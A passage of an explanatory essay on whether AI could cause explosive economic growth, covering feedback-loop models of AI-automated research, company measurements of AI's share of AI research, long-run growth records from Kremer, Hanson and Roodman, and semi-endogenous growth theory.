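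The column's figures for chips and software together imply that AI labour has been growing roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, explosive growth would require AI to take over 14 to 19 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, including physical ones. Jones and Tonetti's estimate for American private business since 1950 is 1.7 percent. If AI labour grew more slowly, the required rate would fall, but the whole process would also be slower. The bottleneck extension therefore leaves explosive growth possible, but only with automation much faster than anything in the historical record.

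Chan and colleagues point out that researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress. The extension removes an assumption that is clearly too favourable to an explosion, but nobody has measured the speed it uses instead.

### Can software do it alone?

An explosion confined to software would need much less of the economy to change, and it could happen sooner. A company can use better software almost immediately, whereas better chips require factories that take years to build. The slower loops may be stronger, though. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works, gives each loop a probability of sustaining acceleration by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These are judgements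 based on an early version of the mathematics, and they assume that AI can already do the research.

Earlier Forethought papers made the same assumption and examined only whether the returns to software research exceed 1. Later models cast doubt on two premises of that approach: that the need for computing to run experiments is no obstacle, and that a large number of weak researchers is equal to a strong one.

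#### Experiments and scarce computing

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If a useful experiment needs one-hundredth of the computing in a final run, OpenAI could run 900 experiments for every final run. Suppose better software then doubles what each chip can achieve. The final run becomes twice as large in effect, and experiments that have to stay at one-hundredth of its size double as well. OpenAI could still run only 900 experiments for every final run, however many AI researchers it had.

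If small experiments remain informative as AI systems grow, the problem disappears, because each improvement in software allows more experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimates supported opposite conclusions in these two cases, and Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and their colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Buying more chips would also relieve the shortage, which is the advantage of the four-sector model. But the process would then go only as fast as chip factories and investment allow.

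#### Capability and efficiency

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops the assumption that many weak researchers are equal to one strong one. Its model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing. The model holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that need people become a bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same computing has to cover more tasks, so the effective number of AI researchers never grows. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

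Each requirement is a ratio that has to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth of AI's efficiency at fixed tasks by the growth of research staff, both as continuously compounded annual rates:

$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} = 1.07.$$

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, an annual rate of 1.93, and about 46 percent of that growth came from software rather than extra computing. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. With an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, the ratio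 is

$$r_C = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1-0.61) \times 0.86} \approx 3.5,$$

where 1.31 is the number that turns growth in the time horizon into a fall in human work.

Capability easily meets its requirement on these numbers, and would still meet it, with a ratio of 1.35, if the elasticity were zero. Efficiency only just meets its requirement, and both ratios are very uncertain. When Tadepalli draws the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both requirements hold in 49 percent of cases, only the capability requirement in 37 percent, only the efficiency requirement in 7 percent and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ tenfold.

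The calculation may be biased towards an explosion. It counts only staff growth as growth in research inputs, although computing for experiments was growing even faster. If computing counted too, with the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill give it, $r_E$ would be about 0.8. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model does not cover shortages of experimental computing. The capability ratio is also based on the assumption that longer tasks are always harder for AI, but a brief decision about which project to pursue could be harder to automate than a week of programming.

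#### Measuring the loop as it operates today

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strongly today's AI speeds up its own improvement, without making assumptions about full automation. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By their estimate, progress would sustain itself if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports from engineers suggest the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared.

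The feedback is therefore about 60 percent as strong as it would need to be for self-sustaining acceleration. Each improvement in software leads to a second that is 60 percent as large, then a third that is 36 percent as large as the first, and so on toward zero. Together, including the first, they add up to 2.5 times the original improvement. Cunningham and colleagues describe the 9 percent as a rough calculation and see signs that it is rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

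They also show how acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI researchers make one of them a hundred times more efficient. Total computing falls only from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency less than doubles. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. AI would probably first improve the processes whose results are easy to check.

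### How much AI research AI does now

The most detailed evidence is *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated closely on more than 90 percent of the work, but no measured area was fully autonomous.

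Anthropic based the index on internal messages and documents. According to Tadepalli, it sorted the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time spent on it, but published only the totals. Outsiders therefore cannot check which tasks count as AI-led, or whether the remaining tasks would hold up progress.

The index also does not measure how much faster research has become. If AI did all the work on the 26 percent of tasks it leads, instantly and for free, the formula for weak links implies that research would be at most 1.5 times as productive at an elasticity of 0.3, and 1.8 times at 0.5. This is consistent with Anthropic's August risk report, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes as finding that AI has made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

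OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in the same month, reports that AI agents work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that OpenAI's research staff work. This compares hours rather than results, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than a person's. Agents still often depend on people to succeed at longer tasks. People stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output.

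Both companies' experience fits the theory of weak links. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks, with computing as another limit. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The cost disease predicts this result when writing code becomes cheap but checking it does not.

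The share of software research that is automated is also weak evidence about the whole economy. Even if 26 percent counted as full automation and applied to every AI company, it would add only 0.26 to the four-sector sum. The rest would have to come from chip research, general research and production, for which no comparable index exists.

Before the companies released these figures, the evidence was mostly opinion. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample supports few conclusions about the field because it is small, most of the 182 people invited did not take part, and many participants came through personal connections. People at the companies see the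 newest systems earlier, but they may have chosen to work there because they already expected rapid progress.

### From an intelligence explosion to an economic one

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration in what AI can do, while an economic explosion is an acceleration in output. The four-sector condition adds both kinds of feedback together, but AI labour raises output only through production and general research. With the numbers used above, 1 percent more AI labour eventually raises output by $f_Y + 0.48 f_A$ percent. If AI did no tasks in production or general research, it could become infinitely good at improving itself without adding anything to GDP.

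The next table assumes that AI does the same share of tasks in production and general research. The middle columns use the Cobb-Douglas function, without weak links. The last column shows the largest effect unlimited AI labour could have, compared with an economy without it, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5.

| Tasks that AI does | Output after AI labour grows 1,000-fold | After it grows 1,000,000-fold | Maximum with weak links |
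|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 20% | 7.7 times | 60 times | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 166 times | 27,500 times | 7.8 times |

All these gains include the effects of the extra investment and new technology that follow, so they could take decades to arrive. At 5 percent automation, even a millionfold increase in AI labour would not triple output. At 20 percent, output would rise sixty-fold without weak links, but would less than double with them.

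An intelligence explosion would cause an economic one only if the new AI were useful for a large and growing share of ordinary work. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that such broad usefulness would follow automatically. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. An AI system can test a change to a training program within hours and learn from the result. Feedback about running a hospital or developing a drug is slower and less reliable, so data could remain scarce in those areas even as AI research accelerates. Mathematics and programming would probably benefit early because answers are easy to check.

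General research also has to speed up, including the work done outside computers. Chan and colleagues note that even AI that was better than people at everything might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulators have to approve new products. Running AI workers throughout the economy also requires enough chips, and physical tasks require enough robots. A company might prefer to keep its chips for research during an intelligence explosion. In Field and colleagues' interviews, half of the 20 researchers with a clear view expected companies to keep AI capable of such research for internal use, partly because computing power is scarce.

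The economic loop can help AI progress even while GDP barely changes. Cunningham and colleagues point out that output in their model can also stand for the revenue of a single AI company. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to improve the AI further. This is already happening, and it can continue for some time because AI companies are small compared with the world economy. As they grow, their spending on chips will increasingly depend on the supply of electricity and capital, and eventually on growth in the rest of the economy.

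An economic explosion can also happen without an intelligence explosion. If AI did 60 percent of production tasks and 10 percent of chip research, but no software research, the sum would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Growth would accelerate because the economy would keep building more and better chips to run the same AI software. The acceleration would be slow because the sum is only just above 1 and each round of feedback would depend on factory production.

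## The growth records used to set the models' numbers

Modellers usually choose a model's numbers so that it reproduces facts about past growth, a step they call calibration. Two of the records they use support different forecasts. American income per person has grown at a steady rate since 1870, which suggests that growth will stay steady. But world output has accelerated over thousands of years, which suggests that growth could speed up again.

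| Record | How researchers build it | What modellers set with it |
|---|---|---|
| US GDP per person since 1870 | Official accounts from 1929 and historians' estimates before that, divided by population | Growth without advanced AI, about 2% a year |
| Maddison's historical accounts | Output per person in each country at common prices, with world totals for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and then at shorter intervals | How growth changes as the world economy gets larger |
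| US industry productivity accounts | Output growth in each industry minus the cost-weighted growth of its inputs | TFP growth, the pace of automation and how fast machines improve |
| Counts of researchers | Research spending divided by the pay of skilled workers | Returns to research, $r$ |
| AI hardware and software trends | Computing per dollar, and the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance | How fast chips and software improve |

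The last three records supplied most of the numbers in the previous three sections, including Jones and Tonetti's estimates for separate industries. These numbers are sensitive to measurement choices. For example, Bloom and co-authors' value of 3.1 for $\beta$, the "fishing out" exponent, depends on adjusting research spending for skilled workers' pay. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, adjusted it for consumer prices instead and got 4.0, which lowers the returns to research from 0.32 to 0.25. Another problem is that the AI trends are short. The software trend that Davidson and colleagues use starts in 2012, and Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI start in late 2022.

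### The American trend line

The American series is popular because it covers more than 150 years on a fairly consistent basis and the United States has been at or near the frontier for most of that time. A frontier economy has little technology left to copy from abroad, whereas a poorer country can grow quickly by copying, so its record mixes catching up with the discovery of new ideas.

Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, show how economists use the series to think about AI. In this 2025 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, they calculate that American GDP per person has grown about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, despite two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity, engines and computers. Their chart then extends the line to 2050 in four ways:

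- The old trend continues, which would make income 63 percent higher in 2050 than in 2024.
- AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which would leave income about 3 percent above the old trend.
- Machines learn to produce everything, and income shoots upwards.
- Machines cause human extinction, and income falls to zero.

Wynne and Derr see little evidence for either extreme and consider the 0.3-point boost more reasonable. That is the low end of Goldman Sachs's range, which runs up to 3.0 points with a median of 1.5. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* notes that the chart omits the rest of that range. A boost of 1.5 points for a decade would put income 16 percent above the old trend, and a boost of 3.0 points would put it 34 percent above.

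The extreme lines are hypothetical sketches, so the chart mainly compares a trend with a small adjustment to it. It shows no scenario between 2.2 percent growth and a singularity, although many growth models give results in that range. The trend also determines only one of the numbers a model needs. A modeller can reproduce 2 percent growth with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of either 0.3 or 0.6, and the choice greatly changes AI's later effects in the model.

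The steadiness of American growth also depends on starting in 1870, as is usual. Roodman puts average growth since 1820 at 1.7 percent a year, which implies that income grew only about 1 percent a year from 1820 to 1870.

### World output over thousands of years

Most estimates of world output before the twentieth century come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. He put average annual income at $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, in 1990 prices. Other researchers have refined the figures for some countries. The French series, for example, draws on wages and prices from 1280 onwards, including records of work on Chartres Cathedral.

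To go back further, researchers multiply estimates of population by a guess at income per person. Roodman assumes that people in 10,000 BC lived on $400 a year, and fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose along with population.

Davidson reports that, on these figures, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. Davidson notes that continuing the pattern would bring 30 percent growth within a few decades. But if the time needed for a tenfold increase had shrunk by the same factor again, the third would have taken only 40 years, and growth would have reached 30 percent before 1950. The acceleration had therefore fallen behind its earlier pace by the middle of the 20th century.

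The world record also measures something different from the American one. Between the years 1 and 1500, world population grew from about 170 million to 425 million, while average income rose by only 21 percent, so population growth accounted for about five-sixths of the growth in output. A model that explains why output accelerated therefore has to explain why population growth accelerated.

### Kremer's model of population and ideas

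Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the acceleration with two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that when income rises above subsistence, population grows until there is no surplus left. If land has a fixed quantity of 1 and a share $f$ of income, output is $A p^{1-f}$, where $A$ is technology and $p$ is population. Holding income per person at the subsistence level $\bar{y}$ gives

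$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/f}.$$

Population can therefore grow only when technology improves. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) found support for this assumption by comparing countries before industrialisation. Better technology had eventually led to larger populations but not to significantly richer ones.

Kremer's other assumption is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use the result. Technology then grows at a rate $cp$, where $c$ is research productivity per person. Combining the two assumptions gives

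$$\frac{\dot{p}}{p} = \frac{c}{f}\,p.$$

Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so population follows a hyperbola. The following table uses Kremer's data. If the equation were exact, the last column would be constant.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
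| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

From the year 1 onwards, the selected values stay within about a factor of two, though growth stopped during some centuries of war and plague. In 4000 BC, the growth rate was thirty times as high, relative to population size, as in the year 1. Kremer's statistical tests give little weight to this discrepancy because ancient growth rates were tiny in absolute terms. The data support strict proportionality much less well than the general claim that larger populations grew faster.

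Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By 1500, the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas had 0.36 and mainland Australia had 0.026. Tasmania had a similar density to Australia but simpler tools, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out. The regions' technology ranked in the order of their size, which would happen by chance one time in 120. The evidence is suggestive, but there are only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Davidson points out, for example, that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

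### Hanson's growth modes

In Kremer's model, growth accelerates smoothly as population rises. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes history instead as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. In the revised version of May 2000, Hanson fits three modes to world output since 2 million BC:

| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed relative to the previous mode |
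|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If another growth mode were faster than industry by one of these two factors, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast rate, but the precision depends on having only two ratios. When Hanson models the same history as a sum of four exponential curves, the next doubling time could be anywhere from 18 days to four years.

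The industrial mode is partly a forecast. It has output doubling every 6.3 years, or growing 11.6 percent a year, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Hanson explained the difference by treating the present as the middle of a slow transition out of farming. If that were right, growth should have kept rising, but it has not.

Hanson's curve fits the data with an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for a hyperbola. Some improvement was inevitable because Hanson's curve has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three.

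### Roodman's fitted hyperbola

Roodman returned to the hyperbola with better statistics. In simplified form, the growth rate of world output, $Y$, is

$$g = sY^{B} + \delta + \text{random shocks},$$

where $s$ reflects investment and $\delta$ reflects depreciation. The important number is $B$, the scale effect, which plays the same part as $\varphi$ in the first section, so any positive value makes growth hyperbolic. Earlier studies drew a curve through the data and treated the gaps as errors. In Roodman's model, a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy and therefore all its later growth.

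Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimates $B$ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Half of the simulated futures reach infinite output by 2047, and the chance that output never explodes is about $10^{-69}$. This probability assumes that the equation continues to hold, so it is not the probability that real growth will remain ordinary.

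The first section's formula, which puts an explosion $1/(Bg)$ years away, can be used to check the date. For an explosion 28 years after 2019, output would already have had to be growing about 6.5 percent a year. It grew about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, and starting from that rate moves the date to about 2069. Roodman finds the same weakness in formal tests. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicts, and growth since 1960 has been slower.

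### How much weight the early figures can bear

Early population figures are largely guesses. One widely used database gives margins of error of 100 percent for 10,000 BC, 75 percent for the year 1 and 25 percent for 1700. Published estimates usually agree more closely than these margins suggest, but mainly because researchers copied or adjusted one another's figures. Some estimates are wrong. Hanson used one that put the population at half a million at some point between 1 million and 500,000 BC, but Roodman noticed that the area and population density behind it multiply to 9.65 million.

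Early income is even harder to estimate. DeLong (1998) inferred it from population growth, using the relationship between the two in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. This method gives a rise in average income from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison later estimated a slight fall over the same period. Since researchers derive the earliest output figures from population, those figures are not independent evidence for a theory about population.

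The fitted date has moved a great deal between studies. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put it at 2052, give or take ten years. Others got quite different answers:

| Fit | Date of infinity |
|---|---|
| Hanson's hyperbola for world output | 2004 |
| von Foerster and colleagues, population | 2026 |
| Johansen and Sornette, population and output | 2052 |
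| Roodman, preferred fit | 2047 |
| The same, with data from 1 million BC | 2041 |
| The same, with annual instead of ten-yearly data after 1950 | 2060 |
| Roodman, with DeLong's output figures up to 2000 | 2022 |
| Roodman, population only | 2175 |

Errors in the level of ancient output make little difference to the projected date of the explosion. When Roodman multiplied the earliest figures by 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, his preferred date moved from 2047 to 2043. Dividing by the same amounts moved it to 2050. The choice of recent data matters more. Population growth slowed sharply after the 1960s, so a fit to population alone puts the explosion more than a century later.

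These tests change all the early figures in the same direction, so they cannot show whether growth rose smoothly or in a few jumps. A smooth rise suggests a process that could continue, while a jump may never happen again. There are few observations to settle the question. Kremer had 37 data points, and the last few dominate the result unless it is corrected for the uneven gaps between them. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population grew exponentially at first, doubling about every 1,400 years, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. If so, the hyperbola describes only the three centuries of industrialisation within a twelve-thousand-year history.

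Roodman accepts much of this criticism. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel's critique of the long record, Roodman concedes that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that the data may be too poor for elaborate statistics to add much. But Roodman argues that critics who reject Kremer's strict proportionality have not ruled out hyperbolic growth, since any scale effect above zero produces it. That is correct. There is overwhelming evidence that growth is much faster now than in antiquity, but only weak evidence that it followed one smooth curve.

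### Why the acceleration stopped

From about 1880, families in the richest countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. It later spread to most of the world, and the global average fell from 4.97 children per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One leading explanation, which Roodman builds into a model of long-run growth, is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

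This broke the loop in Kremer's model, because higher output no longer brought more people to have ideas. To see how much this matters, suppose output rises by 1 percent. Roodman's illustrative model gives capital a share of 0.3, people and their skills 0.6 and natural resources 0.1. Suppose also that society spends a constant fraction of output on research, with returns of 0.25. The table shows how much further output, in percent, each input eventually adds.

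| | Capital | People or AI | Ideas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transition | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| After the transition | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| AI does 75% of work | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| AI does all work | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1.15 |

As with the four-sector sum in the previous section, growth accelerates if the total is above 1. After the transition, education still rises with income, but even if it accounts for half the share for people and skills, the total is only 0.85.

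AI could restore the lost link because an economy can turn output into AI workers, as it once turned food into people. In this calculation, acceleration resumes once AI does more than three-quarters of all work. This threshold is rough because the calculation uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which has no weak links. Davidson makes the restored loop the main argument for taking the long record seriously. The argument requires only that the mechanism behind the old hyperbola would work again with machines in place of people, not that the hyperbola continued through the twentieth century.

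Davidson considers the demographic transition a more likely cause of the end of acceleration than ideas getting harder to find, because the total in the table stays above 1 before the transition unless the returns to research fall below 0.1. Even pessimistic estimates for the American economy are higher than that.

A more serious alternative is that growth never accelerated continuously. Many economic historians see a single great change around the Industrial Revolution. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) presents a model that matches thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a steep rise in less than two centuries. If that change was a one-off, the past provides less reason to expect another.

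The steady American trend also needs an explanation. In the table's terms, feedback alone produces steady growth only if the total is exactly 1, and there is no obvious reason it should be. Davidson gives about 75 percent probability to the semi-endogenous explanation, in which growth has been steady because the number of researchers kept rising, ultimately thanks to population growth. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s without a comparable fall in income growth. The semi-endogenous explanation can account for this because research effort grew much faster than population, at about 5 percent a year after 1948. But research cannot take up a growing share of the workforce forever, so on this view growth would eventually slow without AI, and the American record is a poor reason to expect 2 percent growth indefinitely.

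### Does past acceleration make 30 percent growth plausible?

Expert forecasts follow the American record. In a survey that Davidson describes, economists' average forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, and all of them gave at least a 90 percent chance that growth would average less than 5 percent. However, the organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent American growth, without mentioning the longer record or advanced AI.

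Davidson estimates a more than 10 percent chance that growth will exceed 30 percent this century. This combines a more than 30 percent chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time with a more than one-third chance that such AI would raise growth above 30 percent.

The economist Benjamin Jones, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, reviewed Davidson's work and thought 30 percent growth very unlikely. He objected to the argument that growth has risen tenfold before and so could do it again, because the ratio depends on the starting point. If growth began at 0.03 percent instead of 0.3 percent, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300 percent growth plausible. Growth has risen by about 3 percentage points from either starting point, and nothing in history resembles a rise of nearly 30 points.

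But the same reasoning would have failed in the past. An economist in 1600 who knew that growth had never risen by more than about 0.3 points would have ruled out the 3 percent growth of the twentieth century. Davidson argues more generally that growth has repeatedly moved outside its previous range. This is a good reason not to dismiss 30 percent only because it is unprecedented, but it does not make 30 percent likely, and Benjamin Jones is right that the ratio itself is poor evidence.

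He also objected to the scale of the change. At 30 percent a year, income would rise about 700-fold in 25 years, whereas American income today is only about 100 times the level needed to avoid starvation. The gap is smaller when measured in doublings, at 9.5 against 6.6, but income would still grow more in one generation than through all past progress. Companies would have to replace aircraft, factories and power stations almost as soon as they had built them, and the owners and workers who stood to lose would resist.

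One reply, from Erdil and Besiroglu, is that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest would need no new products. World output is roughly $10,000 per person, so it would rise a hundredfold if everyone could spend $1 million a year. That would take less than 18 years at 30 percent growth. AI could provide some of this consumption, such as expert medical advice, teaching and entertainment, without much new infrastructure. The reply is weaker for other things rich people buy, such as large houses, good locations and other people's time. Abundant advice would also become cheap, and the cost disease would then shrink its contribution to growth.

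## Why one country's steady growth does not settle the forecast

The American record is good evidence that growth has been steady at about 2 percent a year. It is much weaker evidence about why it has been steady, and AI's effect on growth depends on the reason.

### Three models that fit the same line

If total factor productivity (TFP) grows 1.3 percent a year and capital's share of income is one-third, extra investment raises growth in output per person to just under 2 percent a year, close to the American trend. Growth theory has three standard explanations for the 1.3 percent TFP growth.

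In an exogenous model, such as Solow's, the modeller simply assumes it. In a fully endogenous model, such as Romer's, a constant research effort produces it. In a semi-endogenous model, it comes from growth in research effort. For example, if research effort grows 4 percent a year and the returns to research are 0.32, then

$$g_{TFP} = 0.32 \times 4\% \approx 1.3\%.$$

All three models draw the same line through past income, but they respond very differently to changes in research effort:

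| Model | AI doubles research effort once | AI adds 4 points a year to the growth of research effort | Research effort stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | No change | No change | No change |
| Fully endogenous | TFP growth doubles to 2.6% permanently | TFP growth doubles every 18 years, without limit | No change, since effort was already constant |
| Semi-endogenous | TFP growth jumps to 2.6%, then returns to 1.3% | TFP growth rises gradually to 2.6% | TFP growth halves in 25 years |

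In the semi-endogenous model, half of the boost to TFP growth from a one-time doubling of research effort disappears within about ten years, although TFP ends up 25 percent higher than it would have been. If research effort stopped growing, TFP growth would fall to a third of its old rate after 50 years and a quarter after 75. The 2 percent trend would fade with no earlier sign of it in the income data.

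We cannot tell from income data alone which model is right. Counts of researchers help, because they rose too much to fit the simplest version of Romer's model. But they do not show what would happen if research effort suddenly departed from its trend, since both research effort and TFP have risen fairly smoothly. A modeller can also avoid the issue by using an exogenous model and adding AI's effect by hand, as Wynne and Derr did with their 0.3-point boost, but must then base the size of the boost on something other than the growth record.

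### How much of past growth can last

Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, used a semi-endogenous model to ask how much of America's growth was sustainable. They divided growth in output per hour from 1950 to 2007, about 2 percent a year, as follows:

| Source of growth | Points per year | Can it continue indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|
| More education and skill per worker | 0.4 | No, unless schooling keeps getting longer |
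| A rising share of workers doing research | 1.2 | No, since the share cannot exceed 100% |
| A larger population, and so more researchers | 0.4 | Only while population grows |

The three sources account for practically all the growth, so an increase in capital relative to output contributed almost nothing. About four-fifths of the growth came from rising education and research intensity. If both stopped rising, growth would eventually fall to 0.4 percent a year, and income would take more than 170 years to double instead of 35.

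Even 0.4 percent depends on population growth. Fortune (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects the American population to grow only 0.3 percent a year over the next decade. If the population of every country doing frontier research grew that slowly, Fernald and Jones's model would give long-run growth of about 0.1 percent.

The research figures come from dividing technology growth by growth in research effort. In the advanced countries, research effort grew 4.2 percent a year and technology grew 1.6 percent, so each 1 percent of extra effort went with 0.38 percent more technology. Fernald and Jones measure technology in labour-augmenting units. Measured as TFP, the return would be about 0.26, a little below the 0.32 used above.

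Both the split and the pessimistic forecast depend on the choice of growth model. In an exogenous model, the growth credited to research would have happened anyway, and could continue after research effort levelled off. Fernald and Jones also do not know when the slowdown would arrive, and they expect researchers in China, India and other emerging economies to delay it for at least a few decades. China produced almost no science and engineering PhDs in 1978, but by 2010 it was producing 25 percent more than the United States.

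Education's contribution to growth should fade sooner. Average schooling had been rising by about a year per decade, but the rise slowed sharply for people born after 1950 and stopped for the youngest generation in the data. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.4 percentage points of productivity growth in 2025 to a more skilled workforce. This is only one year of data, and the Bureau's measure also reflects changes in workers' ages, but there is little sign so far that education has stopped contributing to growth.

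Fernald and Jones are also unsure whether ideas will keep getting harder to find at the same rate. The difficulty could level off and then fall, rise and fall in waves as major technologies arrive, or become infinite because there is nothing left to discover. The American data are consistent with all of these possibilities because they cover only the levels of technology that the economy has already passed through.

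### How the trend depends on the dates

The 2 percent figure also depends on which years go into the average. The growth rates below are for output per person, which is the US government's output index (FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*) divided by population (FRED's *Population*). FRED is a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The last column shows income in 2050 if each rate continued from 2025.

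| Period | Growth per person per year | Income in 2050 (2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1929–2025 | 2.07% | 167 |
| 1947–2025 | 1.98% | 163 |
| 1947–1973 | 2.50% | 185 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82% | 157 |
| 1995–2007 | 2.20% | 172 |
| 2007–2025 | 1.27% | 137 |
| 2019–2025 | 1.80% | 156 |
| 2020–2025 | 2.67% | 193 |

Growth since 2007 has been about 0.7 points slower than the average since 1947. This gap is more than twice the 0.3 points that Wynne and Derr expect AI to add. Adding their boost to the 2007–2025 rate gives a forecast of about 1.6 percent growth, which is below the old trend that they use as their no-AI case.

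Some of these windows are misleading. A window that starts in 2007, close to a peak, includes a deep recession but not the boom before it. One that starts in 2020 counts the recovery from the pandemic slump as growth but leaves out the slump. Moving that start back to 2019 cuts the rate from 2.67 to 1.80 percent.

Averaging growth over longer periods reduces this problem but does not remove it. Motahar (2025), in *U.S. Economic Growth*, calculates that growth per person averaged 3.0 percent a year in the 1960s, 0.8 percent from 2001 to 2010 and 1.2 percent from 2011 to 2020. Fernald and Jones put growth at 1.76 percent from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. They attribute part of that increase to changes in measurement, including better price indexes and the decision to count some research spending as output.

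The anonymous essay *The 2% per capita growth rule* proposes a good test, which is to fit the trend using only the data available at some past date and see how well it predicts later income. A simple version takes average growth from 1947 to that date and extends it to 2025:

| Last year of data | Average growth since 1947 | Projected income in 2025, compared with actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.36% | 34% too high |
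| 1973 | 2.50% | 49% too high |
| 1980 | 2.28% | 26% too high |
| 1990 | 2.29% | 27% too high |
| 2000 | 2.27% | 26% too high |
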